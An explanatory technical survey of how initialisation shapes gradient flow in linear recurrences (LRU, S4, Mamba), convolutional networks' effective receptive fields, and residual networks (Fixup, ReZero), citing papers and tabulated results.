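HiPPO fixes the recurrence in advance. S4, a state-space model that Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré introduced in 2021, initialises its recurrence with a HiPPO matrix, which training can then change. In a diagonal version called S4D, the eigenvalues typically start at a magnitude of about 0.9995, so 61% of an input remains after 1,000 steps and 0.03% after 16,000.

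### The Linear Recurrent Unit, one change at a time

S4 differs from an ordinary recurrent network in many ways, so its success alone does not show that the HiPPO initialisation was responsible. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) starts with a tanh recurrence inside a six-layer network and changes one thing at a time until the network performs about as well as S4. The resulting recurrence is called the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU). The table gives test accuracy on three tasks from the Long Range Arena, a long-sequence benchmark: classifying CIFAR-10 photographs pixel by pixel, evaluating nested operations on lists, and deciding whether a path in an image joins two points (PathFinder).

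| Recurrence, with changes added in order | Photographs | Lists | PathFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, full matrix | 69.9% | 43.9% | chance |
| Linear, full matrix | 72.2% | 50.4% | chance |
| Complex diagonal matrix | 86.5% | 58.8% | chance |
| Separate parameters for magnitude and angle | 85.4% | 60.5% | 65.4% |
| Magnitude always below 1 | 87.2% | 59.4% | 93.5% |
| Starting magnitudes tuned | 88.1% | 59.4% | 94.4% |
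| Inputs rescaled (the full LRU) | 89.0% | 60.2% | 95.1% |

The largest gain on photographs, 14 points, came from replacing the full matrix with a diagonal one, which changed the coordinates in which gradient descent takes its steps. Expressive capacity does not explain the gain, because the two forms can represent the same functions. The starting eigenvalues do not explain it either. In a wide matrix with Xavier weights they are spread evenly over the disc of radius 1, and Orvieto and colleagues drew the diagonal entries from that same distribution.

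Tuning the starting magnitudes of the eigenvalues added about one point on photographs and on PathFinder, both of which have 1,024 steps. The gain may be small because spreading the eigenvalues evenly over the unit disc already includes some long memories. A fraction 1 − r² of the disc lies beyond radius r, so about five of 256 eigenvalues start with a magnitude above 0.99.

The starting values mattered far more on PathX, a version of PathFinder with 16,000 steps. Moving eigenvalues closer to the unit circle makes the state larger, because old inputs accumulate. For independent inputs of variance 1 and b = 1, the mean square of the state settles at 1/(1 − |λ|²), which is about 50 for λ = 0.99 and 500 for λ = 0.999. At initialisation, the LRU therefore multiplies each input by √(1 − |λ|²), much as chrono initialisation gives an LSTM's input gate the opposite bias to its forget gate. This rescaling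 raised training accuracy on PathX, which had stayed at chance without it, but test accuracy was at chance either way.

The remaining obstacle was the starting angles. When Orvieto and colleagues drew them from the full circle, most states oscillated many times over 16,000 steps and so responded to local patterns. Restricting the starting angles to between 0 and π/10 raised test accuracy to 94.2%. Training also failed with small angles but no rescaling. The network could express a solution from any of these starts, but training succeeded only when a large |λ|, which kept distant inputs in memory, was combined with the right scale and angles.

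S4D's formulas give it eigenvalues with magnitudes near 1 and small angles, and a small factor on the inputs. Since a random start with the same features works about as well, Orvieto and colleagues conclude that HiPPO theory is not the main source of S4's success. *Autocorrelation Matters* (2024) goes further than S4D by giving a random share of the states no decay (|λ| = 1). With a suitable share, the model outperforms the default S4D on the Long Range Arena.

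### Sensitivity to λ

A value of λ near 1 solves the vanishing gradient but creates a different difficulty. The derivative of an input's influence with respect to λ is

dλᵀ/dλ = Tλᵀ⁻¹

In a linear recurrence that multiplies its state by λ at each step, an input's influence after T steps is proportional to λ^T, whose derivative with respect to λ is Tλ^(T−1). For λ = 0.999 and T = 1,000, this derivative is about 368. Lowering λ from 0.999 to 0.998 cuts λ^T from 0.37 to 0.14, and Adam at a common learning rate of 0.001 can move a weight that far in a single step. The small change in λ has such a large effect because the network applies the same λ a thousand times.

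Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, calculate the effect on the whole state. Each past input contributes Tλᵀ⁻¹ times its value to the derivative of hₜ with respect to λ. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the squares of these contributions add up to a mean square of

(1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³

The table applies this formula with b = 1 and gives root-mean-square sizes. Its last two rows add the LRU's remedies of rescaling the inputs and training a parameter ν in place of λ, where λ = exp(−exp(ν)).

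| Typical size | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 2.3 | 7.1 | 22 |
| Derivative of the state with respect to λ | 16 | 500 | 15,800 |
| The same with rescaled inputs | 7.1 | 71 | 707 |
| Derivative with respect to ν, with rescaled inputs | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

λ is below 1 in every column, so no product of Jacobians explodes, but the gradient for λ still grows about 30-fold with each extra nine in λ. Zucchet and Orvieto call this growth the curse of memory, a phrase Li and colleagues used for the width and training time that a distant target requires. Rescaling removes part of the growth. The new parameter, ν, removes the rest because a fixed step in ν changes λ less as λ approaches 1. Neither remedy is complete when neighbouring inputs are correlated, as they usually are in real data. The sensitivity to the angle of a complex λ also grows as its magnitude approaches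 1, even with these remedies, which may be why complex numbers have been of little use in most recent state-space models.

The problem is harder to correct with a full matrix because each entry typically affects every eigenvalue. An orthogonal matrix gives the recurrence dynamical isometry, so gradients neither vanish nor explode, but its weights can still be too sensitive to learn.

To test this, Zucchet and Orvieto trained networks with 64 units to imitate random linear recurrent networks with 10 units. As the imitated network's memory grew longer, a network with a full recurrent matrix did far worse than an LRU with a tenth as many parameters. They then changed the full matrix into an LRU in stages, with the imitated network's eigenvalues near 0.99. Most of the improvement came from restricting the matrix to small blocks along the diagonal. This restriction removes parameters and slightly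 reduces what the network can express, so the benefit must come from easier training.

They found the mechanism in the curvature of the loss at the solution. The steepest directions were about equally steep for full and diagonal matrices. But in the diagonal network each of these directions involved only a few parameters, so Adam could take small steps in those parameters and larger steps in the rest. In the full network they involved many parameters, so Adam had to take small steps in almost all of them.

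### Copying with Mamba

In Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, the multiplier λ depends on the current input, as a forget gate does. Mamba models do much worse than transformers at copying a string or recalling a value stored earlier. The usual explanation is that Mamba compresses the past into a state of fixed size, while a transformer keeps every past position available. This limits Mamba on long enough strings but poorly explains its failures on short ones. A random string of 50 letters contains about 235 bits, whereas the state of a layer with 1,024 channels and 32 numbers per channel holds 32,768 numbers.

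Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, tested whether training was part of the problem. In a small Mamba that failed to copy 50-character strings, the layers mostly responded to the recent past. Replacing one layer with attention solved the task, so they looked for starting weights that would make a Mamba layer behave like attention. The influence of position j on a later position i is roughly

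Cᵢ · (product of the multipliers from j + 1 to i) · Bⱼ

where the vectors Cᵢ and Bⱼ depend on the inputs at those positions. If every multiplier is close to 1, only the product of Cᵢ and Bⱼ remains, which has the same form as a query and a key in attention without the softmax. Trockman and colleagues start the multipliers near 1. They also correlate the weights that produce B and C, so that positions with similar contents influence each other from the outset.

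They tried all sixteen combinations of four changes to the starting weights in a 24-layer network. In the original Mamba, only setting the multipliers near 1 made a significant difference. In its successor, Mamba 2, this change also worked best when combined with the correlated weights and a preceding convolution that starts as the identity. Many of these networks copied perfectly.

Measuring the model's capacity from the default initialisation would severely underestimate it. With the new initialisation, Mamba 2 copied about as well with a state of 32 numbers per channel as it did with 512 from the default. With the default, the length of string it could copy hardly grew with the size of the state. In another test, networks with the default initialisation struggled to learn strings of 1,000 characters, while those with the new one fitted strings of around 4,000.

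Pretraining gave independent evidence, because a Mamba first trained on ordinary text learned to copy well, and some of its layers had developed multipliers near 1 and correlated B and C weights without being initialised that way. The fixed-size state still limits the model, and Trockman and colleagues report that even with the new initialisation, Mamba does not generalise well to strings much longer than those it trained on.

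### Parity needs a negative multiplier

Some failures of linear recurrences do come from expressive capacity. The simplest task that requires a network to track a changing state is parity, in which it must determine whether the number of ones so far is odd. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) reports that LSTMs handle parity well but current linear recurrent models cannot solve it. It cites Sarrof and colleagues' explanation that models like Mamba fail because their multipliers are restricted to the range from 0 to 1.

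When a single layer reads a string of ones, λ and the added term are the same at every step, so each change in the state is λ times the previous change. If λ is not negative, the changes never switch sign. The state therefore settles or keeps moving in one direction, while the correct answer alternates between odd and even. This is consistent with the universality theorem, which assumes exact arithmetic and a sequence length fixed before the width is chosen.

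A model with negative multipliers can easily express the task by multiplying the state by −1 for each one and by 1 for each zero. Every factor in the gradient has size 1, so the gradient along this path neither vanishes nor explodes. Better starting weights could help Mamba copy because its range already included multipliers near 1, but no starting weights can give a model a multiplier of −1 if its range excludes it. Widening the range makes the solution available, but training still has to bring the multiplier very close to −1, because a state repeatedly multiplied by −0.99 fades as fast as one repeatedly multiplied by 0.99.

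## Convolutional networks: the inputs that can matter and the inputs that do

In a convolutional network, a distant input is many layers away rather than many time steps away, as it is in recurrent and state-space models, because each layer takes input from only a small window of the one below. A unit's theoretical receptive field is the set of input positions with at least one path to that unit. Only inputs in this field can affect the unit, whatever the weights, but many of them may have almost no influence when training starts.

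### How the theoretical receptive field grows

In a stack of n layers with windows of k positions, the theoretical field covers 1 + n(k − 1) positions, so it grows linearly with depth. Two devices make it grow faster. A layer with stride s computes its output only at every s-th position, so one step in a later layer spans s times as many input positions. A layer with dilation d has gaps in its window, which put neighbouring entries d positions apart. With both devices, the field r after layer l is

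rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + (kₗ − 1) · dₗ · jₗ₋₁, where jₗ = jₗ₋₁ · sₗ

Both r₀ and j₀ are 1, and j is the product of all the strides so far. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) applies the version without dilation to Impala, an image network used in reinforcement learning. The first convolution has a receptive field 3 pixels wide, and a pooling layer with stride 2 widens it to 5. After that stride, each 3×3 convolution adds four pixels instead of two, so the next two widen the field to 9 and then 13.

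*Real-Time SiPM Pulse Deconvolution for a High-granularity Dual-readout Calorimeter* (2026) describes small networks that find pulses in the signal of a particle detector. Each output needed a receptive field of 20 positions to cover a whole pulse, but the plain convolutional version had a field of only 7. It still worked fairly well, though training could not make an output depend on the other 13 positions. Versions with doubling dilations or with strides reached the required field.

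### Random weights average the gradient

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much each input position in the theoretical receptive field influences one output, using the derivative of that output with respect to the input. They called the region where this derivative is not negligible the effective receptive field. To compute it, they set the gradient to 1 at the central output and 0 at all others, then backpropagated it to the input.

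In a one-dimensional linear network with one channel and independent weights with mean 0 and variance C, the gradient at each position is a sum of k products, each of a weight and a gradient from the layer above. Its mean is 0, and its variance is C times the sum of the k variances from the layer above. When C = 1/k, the variance at each position is therefore the average of those k variances. As the gradient passes backwards through the layers, the total variance over all positions stays the same, as the condition χ = 1 requires, but it spreads out from the centre.

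This is the same calculation as for a random walk. Imagine a walker who starts at the centre and, at each layer, moves to one of the k positions in the window with equal probability. The chance of ending at a given position equals that position's share of the gradient variance. One step has variance (k² − 1)/12, and the variances of independent steps add up. By the central limit theorem, the shares approach a Gaussian curve with standard deviation

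√(n(k² − 1)/12)

The effective field therefore grows only with the square root of the depth n, and its fraction of the theoretical field shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The table applies the random walk to windows of three positions.

| Layers | Theoretical field | Standard deviation | Central positions with 95% of the gradient variance | Typical gradient at the edge, relative to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
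| 5 | 11 | 1.8 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 101 | 5.8 | 23 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 500 | 1,001 | 18 | 73 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ |

The 50-layer network has 3⁵⁰ paths from the output back to the input. About 5 × 10²² of them lead to the centre, but only one reaches a given edge position, because it has to step outwards at every layer. The edge position therefore gets 3⁻⁵⁰ of the gradient variance, or about 10⁻²⁴. In a two-dimensional network of the same depth, the central square of 23×23 pixels makes up 5% of the theoretical receptive field but holds 91% of the variance.

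So a network can start exactly at the critical point, with a total gradient that neither vanishes nor explodes, while the gradient for a particular distant input vanishes, because the critical point fixes only the sum over positions, not how that sum is distributed among them.

The two kinds of receptive field are still easy to confuse. *UCAN* (2026), which describes a network for sharpening images, gives the rule that a layer with dilation d adds (k − 1)·d positions, but calls the result the effective receptive field. The result is the theoretical receptive field, because the rule counts the positions that a path can reach.

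### Assumptions and measurements

The derivation assumes that weights have mean zero and are independent of the gradients they multiply, which is true in linear networks. For ReLU, Luo and colleagues also assume that the signals are symmetric around zero, and that whether a unit is on does not depend on the weights or on the gradient from above. The nonlinearity then scales the variance by the same factor everywhere without changing its shape. They give this factor as 1/4 instead of 1/2, but the error does not affect the shape. For tanh, they rely on small initial weights to keep units in the nearly linear range, and they say the effect becomes hard to analyse as the weights grow.

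The weight variance must also have the same pattern across the window in every layer, and the image must be wide enough that its borders do not interfere. The central limit theorem describes the bulk of the distribution and can be badly wrong at individual positions. At the edge of the 50-layer network, the Gaussian formula overstates the variance by a factor of about 2.6 million.

Luo and colleagues checked the result on random networks with 3×3 windows. Linear networks gave nearly perfect Gaussian shapes. ReLU networks gave slightly less regular ones, partly because the central output unit is sometimes off, which makes the whole gradient zero. Luo and colleagues measured the size of the effective field as the square root of the number of pixels whose gradient was above about 4.5% of the central pixel's. Averaged over 20 runs and plotted on logarithmic scales, this size grew with depth with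 a slope of 0.56, and the ratio of effective to theoretical size fell with a slope of −0.43. The theory predicts slopes of 0.5 and −0.5.

### Dilation changes how many paths reach the edge

Luo and colleagues also replaced three layers in a 15-layer network with layers of either stride 2 or dilation 2, 4 and 8. Both changes enlarged the effective field considerably. In the random walk, a step d times as long has d² times the variance, so the three dilated layers should raise the standard deviation from roughly 3.2 to 8.0 positions. The theoretical field grows proportionally less, from 31 positions to 53.

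The difference is larger if the dilation doubles at every layer. Seven layers with windows of three and dilations of 1, 2, 4, ..., 64 have a theoretical field of 255 positions. Information can then travel from position 1 to position 100 in seven layers instead of 99. The paths are also spread far more evenly. Of the 2,187 paths, one leads to each edge position, one leads to the centre, and no position has more than 21. With random weights, the typical gradient differs by a factor of at most √21, or about 4.6, across the whole field. Without dilation, the same field takes 127 layers, and the typical gradient at its edge is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ of the one at the centre.

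Dilation therefore shortens the paths, as skip connections do in a recurrent network, and also removes the concentration of paths at the centre.

Strides can have a similar effect. If the stride equals the width of the window, the windows do not overlap, so each input position in the field has exactly one path to the output. The field then grows exponentially with depth, and all its positions have the same typical gradient at initialisation.

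Luo and colleagues found that residual connections, by contrast, make the effective field smaller, because they let a gradient bypass a layer without spreading to neighbouring positions. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) measured a related bias towards short paths in four trained convolutional networks with several paths. The average path length, weighted by the size of each path's gradient, was 12–17% below an estimate from the network's diagram alone.

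A designer can also widen the effective field without changing the architecture, by giving larger starting weights to the outer positions of each window. Even in the extreme case, where all the weight variance in a window of three is at its two ends, the field's standard deviation after 50 layers rises only from 5.8 to 7.1. Luo and colleagues tried a milder version on CIFAR-10. It sped up training by 30% in a few cases, but the benefit was not always significant. The extreme version made learning slow because so many weights started at zero.

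### A depth scale for each spatial frequency

*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) extended mean-field theory to convolutional networks with many channels. Its formula multiplies the gradient's variance by χ at each layer and averages it over the window, so at χ = 1 it matches the recursion of Luo and colleagues. The boundary between vanishing and exploding gradients is the same as in fully connected networks. In random networks with 100 layers and 2,000 channels, the measured gradients agreed closely with the theory on both sides of the boundary.

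Xiao and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 600 layers on MNIST with different weight variances. The region of successful training followed a curve of six depth scales, as in the fully connected networks of Schoenholz and colleagues.

Convolution adds something new to the forward calculation. A single image gives a signal at every position, so the theory has to track the covariance between every pair of positions. Each layer first changes these covariances as a fully connected layer would. It then averages each one with those of neighbouring pairs the same distance apart. Any pattern in how the covariances vary across the image is a sum of waves, and averaging shrinks each wave by a factor λ that depends on its frequency. Near the fixed point, the depth scale of a wave is

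ξ = −1/log(χλ)

The χ in this formula is the slope of the correlation recursion at its fixed point. It equals the usual χ in the ordered phase and at the critical point. For windows of three positions with equal weight variance, λ = (1 + 2 cos ω)/3, where ω is the change in the wave's angle from one position to the next. Only a uniform pattern, with ω = 0, has λ = 1. The table uses χ = 1, the critical point.

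| Length of the wave, in positions | Depth scale, in layers | Left after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | unlimited | all |
| 32 | 78 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 19 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10⁻²⁴ |

So even at the critical point, only spatially uniform patterns pass through an arbitrarily deep network without loss. To save computation, Xiao and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images to 8×8 positions before the deep part of the network. The longest wave that fits in 8 positions has a depth scale of less than five layers.

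### Stable gradients, successful training and poor generalisation

Xiao and colleagues first looked for starting weights that give dynamical isometry, which independent Gaussian weights cannot provide in a deep convolutional network. They needed an orthogonal convolution, one that preserves the length of every input. Their method starts with a random orthogonal matrix acting on the channels at a single position, then widens this kernel step by step by convolving it with 2×2 blocks built from random projections.

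On MNIST, a 4,000-layer tanh network with these orthogonal weights reached 95% accuracy after about 7 passes through the data. The same network with critical Gaussian weights was still below 60% after about 60 passes.

On CIFAR-10, orthogonal weights made training succeed but did not prevent generalisation from declining with depth. Xiao and colleagues trained networks of 32 to 8,192 layers. All reached 100% accuracy on the training images except the deepest, which they stopped early. But accuracy on new images fell to about 70% at 2,048 layers, and the deepest network was barely better than a fully connected one. With uniform Gaussian weights, accuracy on new images was already below 70% at 259 layers.

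Xiao and colleagues suspected the loss of spatial patterns was responsible, and tested this by changing how the weight variance was distributed across the window. If all the variance is at the central position, there is no averaging and λ is 1 for every wave. They compared five critical Gaussian initialisations, ranging from all the variance at the centre to an even spread. The closer the spread was to even, the faster test accuracy fell with depth. This is good evidence for their explanation because all five had χ = 1.

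Their final method, delta-orthogonal initialisation, puts a random orthogonal matrix at the centre of each window and sets all the other weights to zero. It preserves the length of every signal and every spatial pattern in it. With this initialisation, tanh networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers all learned in about the same number of passes through the data, without residual connections or normalisation. The 10,000-layer network reached 99% accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

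The extra depth did not improve accuracy. A 50-layer network that kept the images at full size reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues concluded that test performance in plain convolutional networks stops improving after tens or hundreds of layers. They suggested that residual connections and normalisation may therefore improve what a network learns as well as making it easier to train.

Delta-orthogonal weights also show that a network does not need a wide effective field at the start. A stack of 10,000 layers with windows of three has a theoretical field of 20,001 positions, far wider than any image in these experiments. But no signal moves sideways at initialisation, so each unit's effective field is a single position of the stack's input.

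Training can still widen the set of inputs that affect a unit. The derivative of the loss with respect to an outer weight is a sum of products of the gradient at a unit and the signal at a neighbouring position. This sum is not generally zero, so the first update lets signals pass between neighbouring positions. The last layers also average over all positions, so the classifier receives some information from the whole image even before training.

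### Effective fields during and after training

Luo and colleagues observed such widening in networks with ordinary starting weights. They trained a residual network with 17 blocks to classify CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. Its theoretical field was 74×74 pixels. Its effective field grew significantly during training but still did not fill the image. A second network, which labelled every part of street scenes, had a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels. The diameter of its effective field grew from about 100 pixels to almost 150 during training. The initial measurement therefore underestimated the trained network's reach by about a third, while the theoretical field overestimated it more than threefold.

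Training changes both the extent of the square-root growth and the reason for it. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, trained simple networks to judge whether two bright pixels were closer together than a certain distance. In most layers, the weights within each window became nearly equal and positive, so each layer averages the signal itself, not only the variance of the gradient. With stride 1, a bright pixel spreads into a Gaussian whose width grows with the square root of depth. With a stride equal to the window's width, which they used for a related task, the Gaussian's width grows exponentially with depth.

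This averaging is useful when the exact position of a feature does not matter. Tomasini and colleagues found that when a standard image classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, the weights in layers 2 to 6 also became smoother across the window, but those in the first layer and the last two did not.

Measurements confirm that strides enlarge the effective field of trained networks. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) calculated gradients for 5,000 photographs in ResNet-50, a widely used residual network. The standard deviation of the effective field grew from one stage of the network to the next by a factor close to the stride.

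The effective field does not always grow during training. *OCTOPUS* (2026) tracked the effective field of a state-space model that scans each image in eight directions. The field started almost uniform and became sharper and more concentrated as the model learned. A wide field at initialisation can therefore mean that a network has not yet learned which inputs matter.

Engineers now often calculate the theoretical receptive field and mention the effective one as a caveat. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) does this for U-Nets, networks that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again. The theoretical field is 49 pixels wide in the shallowest version, 331 in a version two levels deeper, and more than 640 in the deepest, which is enough to cover the whole image. The paper warns that in the shallowest version, far fewer than 49×49 pixels have a meaningful influence.

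Both limits appear in *Efficient identification of critical regions via Flow Matching-based Monte Carlo initialization* (2025), which uses a U-Net to generate states of a physical system on a grid. The network has a theoretical receptive field of 39×39 sites. On a grid that fits within this field, the network has slight difficulty reproducing the longest-range correlations, which the paper attributes to the declining influence of more distant sites. On larger grids, the network cannot use sites more than about 19 away in each direction, and it underestimates a measure of large-scale order.

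A small field can also be an advantage. Lan, Zeng and colleagues trained residual networks to predict how the grains in a metal grow in *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025). In the equations used to simulate this growth, each point changes according to its immediate surroundings, and an analysis of the effective field confirmed that the networks had learned this local dependence. Even networks trained on a single small simulation could make reliable predictions for larger systems and much longer times.

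In image classification, the widest effective field does not necessarily give the best accuracy. *UniConvNet* (Wang and Xi, 2025) compares the effective fields of trained networks, averaged over 1,000 images. UniRepLKNet-T, which uses very large windows, had a wider field than the paper's own UniConvNet-T but was less accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs (83.2% against 84.2%). These networks differ in many other ways, so a test within one design is more informative. A version of UniConvNet with about 15 million parameters reached 82.7% with windows of 7, 9 and 11 pixels, and 81.8% with windows of 27, 29 and 31.

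Wang and Xi argue that influence should fade smoothly from the centre, as it does in a stack of small windows, because nearby pixels usually matter more. Their evidence that this shape matters comes mostly from inspecting maps of the fields, but the accuracy figures show that enlarging the windows can make a network worse.

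## Very deep networks: the identity solution and residual connections

Adding layers to a network should never raise the lowest training error it can reach. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) argued this by adding layers to a trained shallow network and making each one the identity, so that it copies its input. The deeper network then computes the same function and has the same training error. ReLU allows this copying because the outputs of one ReLU are never negative, and a second ReLU leaves them unchanged.

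Training did not find the identity solution or an equally good one. Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain networks, simple stacks of 3×3 convolutions, on CIFAR-10. A 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one on both training and test images. Overfitting cannot explain this, because it would not raise the training error. With 110 layers the error was above 60%, compared with 90% for random guessing. On ImageNet, a 34-layer plain network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training, and tripling the number of training steps did not solve the problem.

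### Whether gradients were to blame

He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause. Their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's sums to mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of training examples, so the forward signal could not die out. They also checked the gradients in the ImageNet networks and described their norms as healthy, without giving figures. They suspected that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, and left the question of why to future work.

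Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that batch normalisation makes gradients explode exponentially with depth at initialisation in wide fully connected networks without skip connections. Changing the weight variance or the nonlinearity does not prevent this.

In a ReLU network with large batches, each ReLU halves the gradient's mean square and reduces the variance of a unit's signal across the batch from 1 to about 0.34. The next normalisation restores the variance to 1, which divides the gradient's mean square by 0.34. The mean square therefore grows by a factor of 0.5/0.34, or about 1.47, per layer, and the gradient's size grows nearly 700-fold over 34 layers.

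Yang and colleagues also found that a single training step greatly evens out the gradients, so norms measured during training can look healthy even if the initial norms were not. He and colleagues' check is good evidence against vanishing gradients but does not rule out exploding ones at initialisation. Xiao and colleagues later trained plain networks of 10,000 layers initialised with delta-orthogonal weights, so depth alone was not the obstacle.

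### A path that training does not have to find

The solution that He and colleagues proposed is the residual block:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(xₗ)

F is the branch, usually two or three layers, and the skip connection carries xₗ around it. A plain layer has to learn particular weights to copy its input, but a residual block copies its input whenever its branch outputs zero. Kaiming He and colleagues did not expect the identity to be the best function for a block, but they reasoned that if the best function is closer to the identity than to zero, training should find it more easily starting from the identity.

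The Jacobian of a residual block is I + F′, where F′ is the Jacobian of the branch. Multiplying out the product for L blocks gives 2ᴸ terms, one for each choice of which branches a signal passes through. The term that skips every branch is exactly I, for every input and every choice of weights. A plain network can represent the identity only with suitable weights, but residual connections build it into the architecture, so it is present before training begins.

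Skip connections reduced the 34-layer network's error on ImageNet from 28.5% to 25.0%, but the 18-layer network's error was about 27.9% with or without them. On CIFAR-10, the test error of networks with skip connections fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110. A network with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

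The identity term does not guarantee a minimum size for the gradient, because the other terms can cancel it. If F′ = −I in a single block, the whole product is zero. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He et al., 2016) argues that this cancellation is unlikely for every training example at once.

Suppose that at initialisation each branch multiplies the mean square of a gradient by s, and its random weights are as likely to be negative as positive. The cross terms between the branch and the skip connection then average to zero, so the block multiplies the mean square by 1 + s. This factor is never below 1, so the mean square can explode but not vanish.

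### Gates that could become the identity

Highway networks, which Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber introduced earlier in 2015, control the skip connection with a learned gate g:

xₗ₊₁ = (1 − g)xₗ + gF(xₗ)

The gate is a sigmoid with a bias b, like the gates of an LSTM. He et al. tested this and other changes to the skip connection in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10. The third column of the table gives the factor by which the direct path multiplies a signal over all 54 blocks, calculated from the starting biases.

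| Skip connection | Branch | Direct path at the start | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | F | 1 | 6.61% |
| 0.5x | F | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | above 20% |
| 0.5x | 0.5F | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 12.35% |
| (1 − g)x, b = 0 | F | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 12.86% |
| (1 − g)x, b = −6 | F | 0.87 | 6.91% |
| (1 − g)x, b = −6 | gF | 0.87 | 8.70% |
| Learned 1×1 convolution | F | depends on the draw | 12.22% |

A gate on only the skip connection can come as close to the identity as desired, and a 1×1 convolution can equal it. Both designs can therefore express at least what the standard block can, and they have more parameters. Their training error was nevertheless higher, so He and colleagues attribute the worse results to optimisation rather than to what the networks can represent. The plain networks failed in the same way, but here the skip connection only had to learn the identity to match the standard block.

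The amount of signal the direct path keeps does not explain every result. The highway version, which also gates the branch, failed at every reported starting bias from 0 to −5, even though the direct path still keeps about 70% of the signal at −5.

### When the signal doubles at every block

With He initialisation, a ReLU branch produces an output with the same variance as its input. The skip connection adds the input to this output, so the variance doubles at every block. After 54 blocks it has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁶. The gradient's mean square also doubles at each block, because s = 1.

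*Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) proves a lower bound that links exploding outputs to exploding gradients in ReLU classifiers without normalisation. The norm of the loss gradient with respect to a block's input x is at least (ℓ − H)/‖x‖, where ℓ is the loss and H is the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities. With ten classes, H is at most about 2.3. If the outputs explode, a wrong answer produces a very large loss, so the gradient in the early blocks, where x is still small, must also be very large.

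Batch normalisation on the branches controls this growth. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, show that a normalised branch adds a variance of about 1, however large its input is. The variance after l blocks is therefore about l instead of 2ˡ, and only about 1/(l + 1) of block l's output variance comes from its branch. The gradient's mean square then grows as a power of the depth instead of exponentially. Batch normalisation makes gradients explode in a plain network, but they stay manageable in a residual network because the skip connection bypasses the normalisation.

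If this explanation is right, making the branches smaller should work without normalisation. De and Smith multiplied each branch by a learnable number α and trained networks of 16, 100 and 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10, choosing the best learning rate for each. They also tried dividing each block's output by √2, which keeps the variance constant. The second column below gives the calculated mean square of the signal after the roughly 48 blocks of the 100-layer network.

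| Version | Mean square after 48 blocks | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | about 50 | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| α = 1 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| Whole block divided by √2 | 1 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |
| α = 1/√d, for d blocks | 2.7 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| α = 0 | 1 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

In the third row, dividing by √2 keeps the mean square of both the signal and the gradient exactly constant from block to block, yet the 1,000-layer network did not train at any learning rate. The division also scales the direct path down to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its original size over 48 blocks, so the network is far from the identity and almost everything that reaches the other end has passed through many random branches. De and Smith conclude that a stable forward signal is not sufficient for training.

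### Fixup and ReZero

Even with stable gradients, a training step can change the network's output by the wrong amount, because many branches change at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed Fixup so that one step of gradient descent changes the output by an amount proportional to the learning rate η and independent of depth. They show that the updates to different branches push the output in highly correlated directions, so their effects add up. With L branches, each should change the output by about η/L.

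Suppose a branch multiplies its input x by m numbers, a₁ to aₘ. The derivative of its output with respect to one of them is the product of x and the other numbers. A gradient step changes that number by η times the derivative, and so changes the output by η times the derivative squared. For the output to change by about η/L, the derivative should be about 1/√L. Fixup sets the last layer of each branch to zero and multiplies the standard starting weights of the other layers by L^(−1/(2m − 2)), which is 0.14 for two-layer branches and L = 54. It also adds a few learnable biases and multipliers.

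In networks of up to 10,000 layers, Fixup matched batch normalisation's accuracy after one pass through CIFAR-10 at the same learning rate. Dividing blocks by √2 did not work at that learning rate beyond 100 layers.

*ReZero is All You Need* (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) leaves the starting weights unchanged and multiplies each residual branch by a learnable α that starts at zero. At initialisation the whole stack is therefore exactly the identity, the solution that He and colleagues constructed on paper. This gives it dynamical isometry at any width and depth, even with ReLU.

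The weights inside a branch receive no gradient at the first step, because their gradient is multiplied by α, which starts at zero. But α does receive a gradient, and once it is no longer zero, the branch can learn. Bachlechner and colleagues illustrate the effect of α with a chain of L single units that share a weight w. The chain's Jacobian is (1 + αw)ᴸ, so for w = 1 and L = 100, it is 1 if α = 0 and about 10³⁰ if α = 1.

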